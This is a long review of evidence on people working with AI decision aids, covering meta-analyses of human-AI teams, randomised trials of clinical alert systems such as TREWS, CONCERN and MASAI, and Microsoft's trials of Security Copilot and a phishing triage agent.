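If an assistant is 73% accurate, a reviewer who corrects half of its wrong verdicts can overrule up to about 18% of its correct ones before overall accuracy falls below the assistant's own. If the assistant is 95% accurate, the limit is 2.6%. As assistants improve, it therefore becomes harder for reviewers to add accuracy.

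This condition treats all errors as equally bad. A security analyst who overrules a correct "harmless" verdict wastes some time, while one who overrules a wrong one may stop an attack. The pair can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than the assistant alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the pair with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a SOC could safely let software close an alert, the pair should be compared with AI alone.

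Physicians working with a language model can be less accurate than the model alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that, in a trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later studies suggesting that physicians benefit more if they have had training in AI or use the model in a collaborative workflow.

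Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers measured the AI system alone. Without the outliers, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

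The update gives less support to the most hopeful result from 2024, that when people were better than AI, human-AI pairs clearly outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In the newer experiments, pairs outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI system was stronger, but not when people were stronger.

In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the newer experiments, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. For alerts, this result favours an assistant that collects records and leaves the judgement to the analyst, or a deferral rule that gives each whole case to either the analyst or the AI. But the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

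AI agents carried out the 2026 review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples. The researchers describe their own checks as small and call for larger independent audits. The review's results closely agree with those of the 2024 analysis, which people carried out on almost entirely different studies, so extraction errors are less likely to explain the overall pattern.

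### Safeguards against over-reliance

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the assistant's verdict prevents them from copying it. If an analyst misses 15% of attacks, the assistant misses 10% and their misses are independent, only 1.5% of attacks get past both, compared with 10% when the analyst always copies the assistant. In practice the same attacks are often hard for both, so the benefit would be smaller. To get it, the SOC would have to escalate every alert that either of them flags, which adds false alarms.

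Research cited by Singh and colleagues suggests that delaying a recommendation can reduce over-reliance, but may lead people to reject good advice, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI. The delay also loses most of the time the assistant would save, because the analyst has to investigate first. A SOC could delay recommendations only for alerts where a miss would be very harmful. It could also let the assistant collect the records at the start and withhold only the verdict.

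Calibrated confidence scores are meant to direct reviewers' attention to the verdicts most likely to be wrong, but the evidence that they do is weak. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI pairs did not perform significantly better when people saw the AI system's confidence. The scores also do not help when the AI is confident but wrong, as it might be when a theft of files closely resembles the nightly backup.

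*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The intervention combined information about the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of the two.

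An assistant that argues both sides gives the reviewer a reason to doubt either answer. ContextBuddy comes close to this by showing evidence for and against each type of attack, but its evaluation did not include a version that gave a verdict for comparison, so the results do not show that the approach reduces over-reliance. Reviewers can also treat the side with more evidence as the verdict, as some participants did. A language model might write equally convincing arguments for both sides even when the evidence strongly favours one, making a clear case look doubtful.

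Evidence on whether explanations help in general is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 update found that human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by a larger margin when the AI system provided explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong advice. Explanations can therefore raise average performance while making the assistant's mistakes harder to catch.

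Seeded errors are wrong verdicts that the organisation plants on prepared cases to see whether reviewers correct them. The evidence for this practice is mostly indirect, from airport screening and from the experiments in which extra targets made students search better. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases and still misjudged most of those mammograms, so frequent errors are not enough to make people wary. Reviewers probably need immediate feedback when they accept a planted error.

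A SOC that seeds both wrong and correct verdicts can also estimate r and k. Suppose the assistant is 95% accurate, and analysts correct 60% of its wrong verdicts and overrule 2% of its correct ones. They add 3 percentage points of accuracy and lose 1.9, so the pair is right 96.1% of the time. If the seeded errors make analysts so suspicious that they overrule 4% of correct verdicts without catching any more wrong ones, the pair's accuracy drops to 94.2%, below the assistant's 95%.

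## Evidence from hospitals

Researchers tested most of the designs in the last three sections on stored data or simulated reviewers. Hospitals have tried several on real patients, which makes it possible to see whether staff act on the alerts and whether patients benefit. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found only nine studies in which clinicians treating adult medical patients saw an AI system's output while they could still act on it. Six were randomised trials. Most of the nine found faster treatment or more new diagnoses. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of those was randomised.

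The nine studies mainly measured treatment, diagnosis and survival. These outcomes show whether staff responded to a new alert, but not whether they became more or less attentive to alerts in general. Most of the other hospital studies in this section have the same limitation.

### Fewer blood tests with SmartAlert

Hospital doctors often order a daily complete blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets, for patients whose results barely change. SmartAlert, a system built at Stanford, predicts whether a patient's next count will be stable. If the count is likely to be stable, a doctor who orders repeated counts sees an alert that discourages the order.

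In *SmartAlert*, Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised pilot of 9,270 admissions to eight units at two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. Patients had 15% fewer blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert appeared than patients in the control group (1.54 compared with 1.82). The researchers found no adverse effect on the pilot's safety outcomes.

For patients in the control group, the software logged the alert without showing it. Both groups therefore contained patients whose orders met the alert's criteria, which makes the comparison fairer than one between doctors who accept alerts and doctors who dismiss them. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a similar UCLA trial of an alert that discourages doctors from repeating a blood sugar test within 30 days.

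SmartAlert rarely interrupted people. Between late July and early November 2024, it appeared 213 times to 96 clinicians, or about twice each in 15 weeks. When it predicted a stable count, the next count was stable 87% of the time. That is only slightly above the overall rate, since the model's accuracy figures imply that about 83% of all the counts were stable. Because 13% of its "stable" predictions were wrong, the pilot had to check for harm.

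Fixed rules can also reduce testing but may interrupt people far more often. *A Campus Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS* describes an alert at NYU Langone's hospitals that fired 193,000 times in two and a half years. Clinicians decided against the test in nearly 37,000 cases, and orders fell by 20%. About four in five alerts interrupted someone without preventing a test. The hospitals and methods differ, so the two results do not show that SmartAlert would outperform the rule at the same hospital.

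The number of alerts is only part of the burden, since one alert can take much more work to handle than another. *The Burden of a Highly Targeted Alert* describes how a hospital used a broader measure of burden to identify an alert that was ineffective and disruptive despite its narrow targeting, and then switched it off.

The fall in testing during the SmartAlert pilot shows that clinicians heeded some of the alerts, but the pilot did not measure attention directly. To detect fatigue, the researchers would also need to know whether appropriate responses to SmartAlert, or to the hospital's other alerts, declined over the seven months.

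### Sepsis alerts

The independent tests of the Epic Sepsis Model described earlier measured how accurately it predicted sepsis. Four of the studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed instead measured what happened when staff received sepsis alerts.

| System | Patients with sepsis and comparison | Who received the alert | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, five US hospitals | 6,877; alert confirmed within three hours or not | Doctors and other prescribers | Deaths 3.3 percentage points lower |
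| COMPOSER, two US emergency departments | 6,217; before and after launch | Nurses | Deaths 1.9 points lower |
| Machine learning alert, one Thai hospital | 574; shifts assigned at random | Emergency staff, on a shared screen | 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% |
| Sepsis flag and pharmacist message, one US hospital | 598; patients assigned at random | Emergency doctors and pharmacists | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 |

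Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored 590,736 patients and prompted clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. The main study covered patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill they were. The difference was larger, 4.5 percentage points, among patients whom the system had also marked as high risk (Medical Xpress, 2022). The researchers suggested that future systems could reduce the alert burden by prioritizing these patients.

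Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts over two years, so they did not simply ignore the system. This contrasts with the drug allergy alerts described earlier, which clinicians almost always overrode. The 89% figure does not measure how carefully clinicians read each alert or whether they agreed with it.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed clinicians about working with TREWS. The clinicians saw the system as a partner rather than a substitute for their own judgement. They came to trust it through experience and expert endorsement, even without understanding how it worked. The interviews help explain why clinicians used TREWS, but the study did not test whether trust made them better at telling true alerts from false ones. Some of the researchers behind the TREWS studies had ties to Bayesian Health, which markets the system.

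### Why quick responses can look lifesaving

The comparison between quickly and slowly confirmed alerts is confounded, meaning that something other than response time may explain the difference in deaths. For example, Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that an alert may wait more than three hours because the care team is small or overwhelmed, and an overwhelmed team may also provide worse care in other ways.

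Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger alerts, half on calm shifts and half on busy ones. Staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours on calm shifts, but only 40% on busy shifts. The death rate is 12% on calm shifts and 18% on busy shifts, and confirming an alert within three hours doesn't change either rate.

| Alert confirmed | Deaths on calm shifts | Deaths on busy shifts | All deaths |
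|---|---|---|---|
| Within three hours | 48 of 400 (12%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 84 of 600 (14%) |
| Later or never | 12 of 100 (12%) | 54 of 300 (18%) | 66 of 400 (16.5%) |

Quick confirmation appears to reduce deaths by 2.5 percentage points, even though it has no effect. Researchers could correct for this by comparing patients on equally busy shifts, but only if they had recorded how busy each shift was. Adjusting for the patient's condition would not be enough.

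Differences between patients can bias the result in either direction. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss TREWS alerts for patients whose sepsis was complex or atypical, and these patients may have had a worse outlook whatever the response. But staff may also rush to the sickest patients, which would make quick confirmation look less beneficial than it was. Taj and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias for these reasons. To find out whether TREWS reduces deaths, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients, shifts or wards to receive its alerts or not. Researchers could then compare deaths among all patients in the two groups, however quickly staff responded.

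### COMPOSER's "indeterminate" result

COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, uses conformal prediction to measure how unusual a new patient's data are compared with past examples. If the data are too unlike anything the model learned from, it makes no prediction about sepsis and labels the case indeterminate instead of raising an alarm. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way to reduce false positives.

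COMPOSER labels unfamiliar cases indeterminate and sends no alert, whereas A2C sends them to an expert. Nobody has to look at the patient after an indeterminate result, so it works more like suppression than deferral. This saves staff from alerts based on unreliable predictions, but an unusual form of sepsis might not trigger an alert. A hospital that uses such a system should count how many patients with sepsis received only indeterminate results.

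COMPOSER caught 80% of sepsis cases with a precision of 20.1%. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, so a nurse would see a true alert about once every three months. The load on each nurse was light, partly because the hospital spread the alerts over many people. The monthly alert rate per nurse is one of the few direct measures of alert burden in this research.

When an alert appeared, the nurse had to say what they intended to do, such as notify a physician immediately. After the launch, the share of patients who received all the recommended early sepsis care rose by 5 percentage points. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted from earlier trends (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The model accounted for season, patient numbers and severity of illness, but no other hospital served as a comparison over the same period, so the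 benefit attributed to COMPOSER could include the effect of other improvements in the emergency departments' sepsis care.

Patients received antibiotics sooner only when nurses had said they would notify a physician immediately. This suggests that the alert worked by prompting a conversation, but this evidence has the same problem as the TREWS comparison. Nurses probably chose immediate notification for patients who already looked ill, and those patients might have received antibiotics quickly anyway.

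### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The Thai trial avoided this problem by randomising shifts in one emergency department. On some shifts, a machine learning system showed its alerts on a screen visible to all staff. On the others, staff had conventional alerts based on fixed rules. Because staff had alerts on every shift, the trial could test whether a better monitor helps, but not whether an alert is better than none.

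The new alert increased the share of patients treated within one hour by 8.3 percentage points, or about one extra patient in every 12. The share treated within three hours rose from 89.0% to 94.5%. But the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, so many patients just over the one-hour limit may have moved just under it. Staff also knew which alert they had, and Taj and colleagues raise concerns about how the trial identified patients after it had assigned the shifts. The results do not include a measure of attention, and faster treatment could come from earlier warnings, a more visible screen or fewer false alarms.

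The pharmacist trial, at a single US hospital, provides stronger evidence of a benefit to patients. The AI system added a flag to the patient's record without interrupting the doctor and sent an automatic message to a pharmacist. Patients assigned to this arrangement received antibiotics 42 minutes sooner than the other group. In the 28 days after they arrived, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the other group. Taj and colleagues judged this trial to be at low risk of bias.

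The design divides the work among doctors, pharmacists and the AI, since a pharmacist can prepare the drug or contact a doctor who has missed the flag. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Faster treatment also does not show that the doctors were more attentive, because the pharmacist may have made up for their lapses.

### Sending deterioration alerts to a separate team

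Hospitals also use AI to detect patients whose condition is getting worse for any reason. One system, the Epic Deterioration Index, predicts whether a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need a rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who come to the bedside. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, calls it the most frequently used system of its kind.

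RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends the index's most serious alerts straight to the rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group first checked how often the alerts fired and for which patients, then adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. According to HIT Consultant, a trade publication, busy bedside nurses and doctors often miss a score that only changes on a screen.

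RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the system, the share of these patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

Part of the fall in deaths probably reflects differences between the patients before and after. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. The hospitals also trained staff and added other alerts to the record, and the researchers attribute the benefit to the whole package. If staff began to measure vital signs more often, they might have recorded brief abnormal readings that moved less seriously ill patients into the high-risk group. The death rate in that group would then fall even if care stayed the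 same.

The study shows that the rapid response teams acted more often, but the number of activations does not measure how well they judged alerts. A team that attends every alert may be attentive or may have stopped being selective. More visits also mean more work for the team, so the hospital may have moved part of the alert burden from the ward to the team.

In an older programme at 19 US hospitals, an AI system called Advance Alert Monitor calculated a risk score every hour. High scores went to trained nurses at a remote site instead of directly to the ward, and the nurses contacted the hospital's rapid response team only when they were concerned. About 8% of the hospital stays reached the alert threshold. Taj and colleagues report that deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower at hospitals where the programme was running than at hospitals that had not yet started it. The staggered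 launch allows a better comparison than a simple before-and-after study, but hospitals with stronger response teams may have started earlier.

Remote nurses have an advantage over bedside staff because reviewing alerts is their main task. They can check the record without leaving a patient, much as air traffic controllers can check a conflict alert on radar. But the published mortality results do not show how many real cases the nurses missed or whether their judgement declined over a shift.

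### CONCERN and the meaning of escalation

The AI system CONCERN warns staff without interrupting them. It uses patterns in nurses' records, such as extra measurements or comments, because nurses often watch a patient more closely when they are worried. A coloured score in the patient's record then shows this concern to the rest of the team. The system therefore depends on nurses' judgement.

Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested CONCERN for a year in 74 units at two US health systems. They randomly assigned 37 units to receive its scores and the other 37 to usual care. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients in the CONCERN units had a 36% lower risk of dying at any given point in their stay (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). They also had shorter stays and a slightly lower risk of sepsis.

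The CONCERN trial randomised whole units, which makes it the strongest evidence that sharing deterioration warnings can reduce deaths. The effect is surprisingly large for a score that staff could choose to ignore, and its cause is somewhat uncertain. Patients left the CONCERN units sooner, and the main result did not count deaths after discharge. The trial also measured patients' outcomes rather than staff attention, so it does not show whether doctors noticed more signs of danger or acted sooner on those they already knew about.

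The risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher in the CONCERN units. This may have been a benefit, if staff moved patients in time to save them, although many studies count such transfers as failures because they mean the patient got worse. The RWJBarnabas study likewise reports more rapid response calls alongside fewer deaths. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*, on a non-randomised study, reports that alerts made escalation 43% more likely and death less likely.

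*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated the Epic index at one academic hospital and treated escalation as a bad outcome. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be similar except that only the first triggered alerts, which limits the confounding that affects the TREWS study. At the threshold, the alert and the discussion it prompted between nurses and physicians reduced escalations by about 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 points.

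The two kinds of result are compatible, because an early alert can prevent a crisis in one patient and prompt a necessary transfer in another. A hospital therefore cannot judge an alert by the number of escalations alone. A team worn down by false alarms might also escalate less, which would look like success in a study that treats fewer escalations as better.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less certain. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) reports that the adjusted risk of non-palliative death on a general medicine ward was 26% lower after the launch of CHARTwatch, a warning system, than before. Among high-risk patients, the rate of such deaths fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, but this difference could be due to chance.

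### Warnings from heart recordings

Only one randomised trial in the review by Taj and colleagues found fewer deaths. It used AI to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covered 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. When the AI system predicted a high risk of death, it warned the responsible physician. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

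The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk recordings. These patients also received more intensive care when their physicians got a warning, which supports the idea that the alerts prompted action. However, the upper end of the confidence interval is close to 1 (no effect), so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

A trial like this can show that an alert helps patients without detecting any alert fatigue it causes. The researchers randomised patients, so the same physician could have patients in both groups. If the warnings made a physician less attentive to other alerts, patients in both groups would be harmed, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The SmartAlert pilot has the same limitation, because its software chose which patients' alerts to display. Randomising physicians or whole units, as in the CONCERN trial, can capture such effects because everyone in the comparison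 group works without the new alerts.

A second Taiwanese trial, with 13,631 patients, found no effect on deaths. Its AI system used electrocardiograms to warn doctors that a patient's heart might be pumping too weakly. Doctors diagnosed the condition within 30 days in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% of the others, but 30-day mortality was almost the same (4.3% and 4.5%).

The second trial measured doctors' decisions, which is rare. Doctors did not order more heart ultrasounds overall, but the share of ultrasounds that confirmed a weak heart rose from 20.2% to 34.2%. The alert apparently helped them choose which patients to test. But Taj and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias because the researchers had changed the main outcome and updated the trial's registration after they finished collecting data.

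### Dividing mammograms between readers

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is the clearest test of dividing cases between AI and people. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about half the women to this standard reading. For the rest, an AI system determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 to 10. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the system reduced checking but did not suppress any cases.

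*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported the number of cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) added the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. These may include cancers that the mammogram readers missed.

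| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard reading by two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

In the trial, AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost the same share of false positives. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI support was therefore not much worse at preventing interval cancers, and it may have been better.

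The share of cancers detected at screening, rather than between screenings (interval cancers), rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Much of this increase came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, the rate would have risen to 78.4% (338 of 431). Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier can help patients. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two.

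In MASAI, interval cancers provide a check on missed cases that most alert studies lack, but the trial did not measure radiologists' attention directly and cannot show why they found more cancers. The score may have made them look harder at high-risk images, the marks may have pointed them to cancers, or the lighter workload may have helped them concentrate. Automation bias might also have led them to pay less attention to low-scoring images, but any such loss was too small to outweigh the overall gain in detection.

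Reading mammograms also differs from responding to an alert on a ward. A radiologist sets aside time to read a batch of images, has all the main evidence on one screen and does not have to leave another patient. Targets are still rare, so the low-prevalence effect can occur, but the AI system changes the order or depth of work that radiologists were already going to do, without interrupting anyone. A sepsis alert creates a new task at an unpredictable moment. Success in screening is therefore better evidence for AI that sorts an analyst's queue than for AI that sends doctors more warnings.

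### Silencing bedside alarms

Automatic suppression could spare hospital staff many bedside alarms, most of which need no clinical action, but it is risky in intensive care. Monitors there warn of events that can kill within minutes, so if the system suppresses a true alarm, staff may not find out in time to intervene.

Much of the technical work has used stored recordings. In 2015, PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, held a competition to identify false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care. It scored each entry as

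score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5FN)

where TP is the number of true alarms the software kept, TN the false alarms it suppressed, FP the false alarms it kept and FN the true alarms it suppressed. Suppose software judges 40 true alarms and 60 false ones. If it suppresses 50 of the false alarms and two of the true ones, it scores 81% (88/108). Staff would hear half as many alarms, but 5% of the true ones would be silent. The formula treats a missed true alarm as five errors, and a hospital might reasonably consider a missed cardiac arrest far worse than that.

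Better software can reduce alarms and still be too unreliable to work alone. In one comparison of alarms for remotely monitored patients, a machine learning model raised fewer alarms than simple limits on vital signs and was better at identifying clinically important events, with an area under the curve of 66% compared with 56%. But a model with a score of 66% would still often rank a stable patient above one who needed help.

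CalmWave has reduced alarms in live intensive care. It recommends changes to alarm settings, which nurses can make, so it is more like an assistant than an automatic filter. *CalmWave’s pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms*, from the US hospital group Wellstar, reports that interruptions fell from 68 to 36 an hour during the first six weeks there. Patients' average exposure to alarms fell from 25 to 14.4 hours per stay. Wellstar also says that nurses who followed the recommendations received warnings of deterioration up to 15 minutes earlier.

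These are a customer's promotional figures for a short pilot. They show that a hospital can make intensive care much quieter, but not whether nurses responded better to the remaining alarms. "Up to" 15 minutes is the best case rather than the usual one. The figures also do not measure missed events, which matter most for safety.

Checking for missed events would take a lot of work. At Wellstar's rate of 32 interruptions removed an hour, a hospital would remove 768 a day. If it reviewed 3,000 of the removed alarms at random and found no true ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, by the earlier rule for sampling suppressed alerts. At that share, the hospital would miss one true alarm about every 31 hours. A safer trial would first run the new settings silently while staff still heard every alarm, and compare the alarms the settings would have removed with what happened to the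 patients.

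## Evidence from security operations

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps security analysts in their ordinary work. Ndichu and colleagues graded the evidence in 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, from a search covering 2015 to 2026. Only nine used data from a real security operations center (SOC) or a system in operation. Most of the rest used public benchmarks, which are shared datasets for comparing systems.

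| Purpose of the AI system | Real SOC data or use | Benchmark or detailed simulation | Limited or synthetic data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alerts | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Ranking and routing alerts | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Linking related alerts | 0 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Language models | 2 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| All | 9 | 65 | 13 | 87 |

Even the nine studies in the top grade provide little evidence about analysts. DeepCASE and the 2023 filter by Ban and colleagues ran on stored alerts, and Yang and colleagues counted alerts without testing a system. Participants in Microsoft's trial worked on staged incidents. The study that most clearly followed analysts through live work examined how they used a language model, but it did not measure how well they judged alerts. Four of the nine studies share authors with the survey, although colleagues without that conflict graded them.

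### Why benchmark results may not carry over

Many benchmarks contain network traffic or system logs rather than alerts. About two-thirds of the filtering studies used CICIDS2017 or its successor, which contain records of connections between computers, each labelled as an attack or harmless. Neither dataset includes what an analyst decided or which activity the organisation tolerates, so a system can score well on them without learning to recognise a benign trigger.

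Attacks are also far more common in these datasets than in a working SOC. They make up roughly a fifth of the records, whereas Yang and colleagues linked about 0.01% of alerts to a successful attack. A model that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events would have a precision of 96% on these datasets, but about 1% at a base rate of 0.01%.

Researchers can inflate a score further by training a model on data from after the test period, which would not have been available at the time. A model can also learn quirks of one network, for example that a certain machine is always harmless because it is the organisation's own scanner. Only one of the 87 studies tested a system in more than one environment. Ndichu and colleagues add that researchers seldom publish failures, and advise readers to treat the reported results as upper bounds.

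A model's performance also depends on the information it receives. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a benchmark test in which four language models read only brief summaries of the activity and recognised none of the real attacks. One called everything harmless. The models did better on the attacks when they could search the underlying logs.

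### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Security Copilot, Microsoft's language-model assistant for security teams, summarises incidents (groups of related alerts), explains what a suspicious script does and suggests responses. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials that Microsoft ran between October 2023 and January 2024, one with 149 novices and one with 147 security professionals. Everyone used the same Microsoft security software, and a random half also had Copilot.

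Participants investigated two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one in which a fraudster had taken over a mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions about the scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary. Experts had listed 15 key facts that a good summary should contain.

| Measure | Professionals with Copilot | Professionals without | Novices with Copilot | Novices without |
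|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score, out of 15 | 9.74 | 9.07 | 9.67 | 7.15 |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15 | 6.95 | 4.67 | 10.61 | 5.89 |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | 23.1% | – | 25.9% | – |

Professionals with Copilot scored 7% higher than those without it, and novices 35% higher. Nearly all of the professionals' gain came from the questions that asked them to explain scripts. Their scores on the other two sets of questions hardly changed, and they took 26% longer on the questions about how to respond. Microsoft attributes this delay to Copilot often taking more than 20 seconds to open.

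The summaries are weaker evidence than the scores. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and a language model graded the summaries by checking for the key facts. The model had no instructions to check for unsupported claims, so a summary with invented details could still get full marks.

Both incidents were real attacks within the exercise, so nobody had to pick an attack out of a queue of harmless alerts. The trials show that an assistant can help people understand an attack they already know about, but they did not measure how many attacks people would miss. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the tasks closely matched Copilot's features and that real work would match them less often.

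In the one question that bears on tiredness, the novices rated how far they agreed that the task was draining. Those with Copilot averaged 43.5 out of 100 and those without it 45.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Copilot group did find the task less effort (53.5 compared with 64.0). The study covered a single session, so it cannot show whether an assistant prevents alert fatigue.

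Users were also poor judges of how much time they had saved. Novices with Copilot estimated that it saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only five minutes longer. Part of the gap arose because many people without Copilot gave up or guessed, but the result is still a reason to distrust self-reported time savings.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the trial's outcome, and its marketing sheet, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, calls the professionals' results "astounding". Random assignment reduces bias in the comparison between groups, but Microsoft chose the tasks and measures, and Ndichu and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has repeated the trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports another Microsoft trial, which found 35% higher accuracy and 30%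 shorter times with Copilot. Its participants fixed sign-in and device problems rather than judging alerts.

### Faster closing in live operations

Microsoft researchers also studied customers' real incidents. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024 to compare 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not. They measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident to when someone marked it resolved, and tested whether it fell more at the adopters than at the other organisations over the same months.

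In the first two months, any difference in resolution time between adopters and the comparison could have been chance. From the third month, adopters resolved incidents 30% faster than expected from the comparison. The p-value was 0.049, only just below the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance, and the standard error implies a plausible range from almost no reduction in resolution time to a reduction of about half. Most of the alternative analyses gave similar estimates, but several were not statistically significant.

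Bono and colleagues say they cannot prove that Copilot caused the change. An organisation might buy Copilot because its security budget has grown, and also hire analysts and buy other software. Organisations that expect to benefit most are also the most likely to buy it, so the estimate may overstate what others would gain. Bono and colleagues excluded incidents that took longer than 12 hours to resolve and adopters that had used Copilot fewer than 200 times.

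A shorter time could mean that analysts found the evidence faster, or that they accepted Copilot's summary without checking it and closed the incident. The data did not show whether each decision was right, so the study cannot distinguish between the two.

### When an agent calls a phishing email harmless

A later Microsoft trial did measure how many attacks analysts caught. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft staff had reported, 11 of which were malicious. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. A third got the emails in the same order but did not know that AI had sorted them.

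The agent judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono added mistakes for analysts to notice by giving some emails the wrong verdict and a plausible explanation. Each queue included one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. The researchers told analysts in the second group that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

| Email and agent's verdict | Right answer, analysts who saw the verdict | Right answer, analysts without AI |
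|---|---|---|
| Malicious, marked malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly marked harmless | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, marked harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | 46% | 52% |

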